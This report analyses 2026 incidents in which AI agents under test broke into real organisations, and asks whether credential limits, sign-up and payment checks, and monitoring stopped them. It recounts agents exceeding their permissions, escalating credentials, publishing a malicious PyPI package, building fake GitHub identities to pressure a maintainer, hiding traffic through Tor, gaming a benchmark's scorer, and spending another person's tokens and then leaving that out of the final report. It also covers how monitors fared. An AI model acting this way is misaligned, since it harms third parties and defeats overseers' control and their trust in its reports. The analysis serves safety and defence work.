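Limits on credentials blocked some unauthorised access. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials for a single Hugging Face machine. The agent could use them to read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems rejected its requests for wider access.

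However, a credential's scope restricts agents only if the software enforcing it is secure. In June, some OpenAI agents exploited a flaw in a package service to turn the shared credential OpenAI had given them for fetching packages into an administrator's credential. In July, agents obtained the key that the service used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to make valid administrator tokens. This key had nothing to do with payments, but a company that signs payment mandates for its users also depends on a secret signing key.

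According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate environments also shared their findings through an unsanctioned message board. They found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Greenblatt, who works for the safety group Redwood Research, was one of three investigators who spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The other two work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

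A defence that relies on each agent failing separately is weaker when agents share what they find. Once one agent had posted a working credential, the others could use it without finding their own.

### PyPI: a phone number the agent couldn't pay for

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the breaches that the company disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its AI model Claude might have reached the internet, and found six that led to break-ins at three organisations. In each exercise, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

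Two of the three cases involved little friction. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The models got in through weak passwords and well-known types of security flaw, and no step required them to appear human.

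Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company's systems would install it. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address. The email providers it tried wanted a phone number, which cost money. The model looked for a free number, tried to use payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency, all without success.

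The agent then found a free email provider that didn't ask for a phone number and whose addresses PyPI hadn't blocked, so it no longer needed to pass the payment check that had stopped it.

The checks did slow the agent down. In its more detailed September assessment, Anthropic numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881. The model had settled on the plan by action 69 and published the package around action 1,400, so about 70% of the actions came in between. Anthropic says the runs in all its incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If every action took about the same time, the model published the package between seven hours and a day after settling on the plan. Someone could have stopped the model in that time, but nobody was watching it live.

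The delay also left records scattered across several services. Each email provider could see only the agent's attempt to register there, and PyPI saw only the address that finally worked. None of them could tell that an agent was spending hundreds of actions searching for an email address and a phone number. Anthropic had the whole record and read it later.

An agent can also learn from a check that it is dealing with the real world. PyPI's registration page had protection against bots, and the model remarked that this "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it decided that it was probably in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed that moment and asked the model why it was going ahead, it said, among other things, that it would stop if it met genuine-looking identity verification. The model's answers to such questions contradicted each other, so this promise isn't very reliable.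 Still, a confused agent that has no wish to harm anyone might stop at an identity check because it realises that its actions are real. The argument from friction doesn't usually consider this effect.

The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's automated security removed it. In that time it ran on 15 real systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

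In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that the model was reckless. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with a reminder that only named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% when three of its own turns came in between. An instruction in a prompt can therefore become less effective as the agent works, unlike a spending limit on someone else's server.

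### GitHub: a maintainer who refused

AISI ran hacking exercises on two simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan, so they weren't separate attacks.

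That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where developers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

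GitHub's sign-up process evidently didn't stop the agent, which created an account before approaching the maintainer, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by Willison. GitHub later confirmed that the agents' activity had broken its terms of service, but it can enforce those terms only after someone notices a breach.

The maintainer's refusal is the clearest success for friction in any of these cases. The maintainer was judging the code rather than who was asking, which is what a CAPTCHA or a bank's identity check tests, and a convincing set of fake people doesn't make malicious code safe. Agents also sent files and messages directly to people. One member of the public who suspected malicious code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

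Review by maintainers may not always stop an unauthorised agent, because projects differ in how carefully they check changes and an agent that fails with one maintainer can approach another. AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, with little margin, rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

An agent can avoid having to sign up by using an account that another agent has abandoned. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public, tried account recovery, and registered accounts with outside network providers.

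### A wallet whose key was already public

In October, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had spent funds from a cryptocurrency wallet that wasn't its own. This happened on 26 June, while OpenAI was training an internal model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family. The agent's task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and, if necessary, to put small programs called smart contracts on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain that charges fees in test tokens. OpenAI "supplied no funded wallet", as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, and gave the model no permission to spend from an account it found for itself.

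The agent first tried to get test tokens from faucets, services that give them away. Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts* reports that those attempts failed. The coverage gives no reason, so it is unclear whether a CAPTCHA or some other human check stopped the agent. The agent then checked 362 addresses linked to recovery phrases publicly known among developers. Anyone who knows a wallet's recovery phrase can get its keys. One of the wallets held enough tokens, so the agent signed the transaction with that wallet's key and completed its task.

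Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that OpenAI has redacted the amount taken and that nobody has identified the wallet's owner. The tokens had no market value. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, the model's reasoning briefly addressed whether using them was ethical and described the funds as "effectively abandoned", and its final report omitted the spending.

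Once the agent had the key, no human checked its actions. The only remaining barrier was the agent's own judgment about whether it needed the owner's permission.

Free Press Journal repeats a warning that the model would have taken real money on Ethereum's main network. The model might have tried, but a wallet there with a public recovery phrase is unlikely to hold money for long, since anyone who knows the phrase can empty it. The case is better evidence of what the agent was willing to do than of how much it could have stolen.

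### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Incident | When it began | Who connected it to an AI agent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest breach that Anthropic disclosed in July | April | Anthropic, 24 July | About 3 to 4 months |
| A fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, August | About 7 months |
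| AISI's exercises | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | 3 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, 25 September | 13 weeks |

Some defenders noticed part of an attack sooner. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI, and PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour. But the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't detected its models.

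AISI was the quickest to connect an attack to its agents, partly because the agent's traffic was conspicuous. To get around some of GitHub's restrictions, the agent used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI's security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic, and staff shut down every run within about an hour of the alert. The restrictions hadn't kept the agent off GitHub, but they made it easier to detect. This helped because AISI was monitoring the traffic and could stop the runs.

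OpenAI had chances to stop its agents before the break-in. Around 26 May, more than six weeks earlier, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

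Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered a quicker response. The agents tripped several alarms, but the people who saw the alarms treated them as problems with a test. This matters more for the argument from friction than the nine days in the table, because people usually hope that a rogue agent will trip an alarm before it does serious harm.

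One of the investigators, in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, calls the break-in "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Whether later break-ins go unnoticed will depend partly on monitoring, where Anthropic's results have been mixed. Its first search missed the January breach. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. When it tested new monitors on the old incidents, those that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because it too treated Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated as true.

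### Identity checks that nobody tested for real

No published account describes an agent facing a bank's know-your-customer check. The agents didn't need bank accounts, so the incidents can't show whether such a check would have stopped them. The agents also didn't have to find somewhere else to run. Anthropic reports that Claude didn't copy itself out of its test environment in any of the three July cases.

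RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, tests self-replication as a set of smaller tasks, including getting hold of a model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, and keeping copies running. Models from early 2025 could already do many of these tasks, such as starting up rented cloud computers, but they struggled with identity checks.

That finding is out of date, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on much more capable models. It also has a limitation that testing newer models won't remove. A benchmark has to simulate a bank's identity check, because passing a real one under a false name would be fraud. A simulated check can measure whether an agent produces a plausible document, but it can't easily reproduce a bank that watches the account for months afterwards or a helper who goes to the police.

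### Whether the new agent infrastructure played a part

In the published accounts, no agent used a signed web request, a payment mandate or x402 to do harm. At Hugging Face, the agents relied on software flaws and exposed credentials. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model exploited weak passwords and used basic attacks. Mythos 5 used ordinary sign-up forms at PyPI and GitHub, and the wallet's key was public before the agent looked for it. These cases count against the claim that existing friction would stop an unauthorised agent, but they are not evidence that systems built for agents caused the harm.

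OpenAI's shared credential for its package service is the closest to an exception, because OpenAI issued it for agents to use. It was internal, not a commercial product, but it had the usual weakness of a shared key: OpenAI couldn't use it to single out one agent and cut it off. OpenAI removed the credential from new research work after the July outage.

In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 got stuck because it had no money for a phone number. With a funded wallet, it could have bought one from any seller that accepted its tokens, and might have published the package hours earlier. A virtual card limited to approved shops would have helped only if one of those shops sold phone numbers.

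The agent working on Sepolia went looking for other people's wallets after it failed to get free tokens. A small budget from OpenAI would have paid the fees. Agents with a legitimate way to pay may have less reason to take someone else's, at least until the budget runs out.
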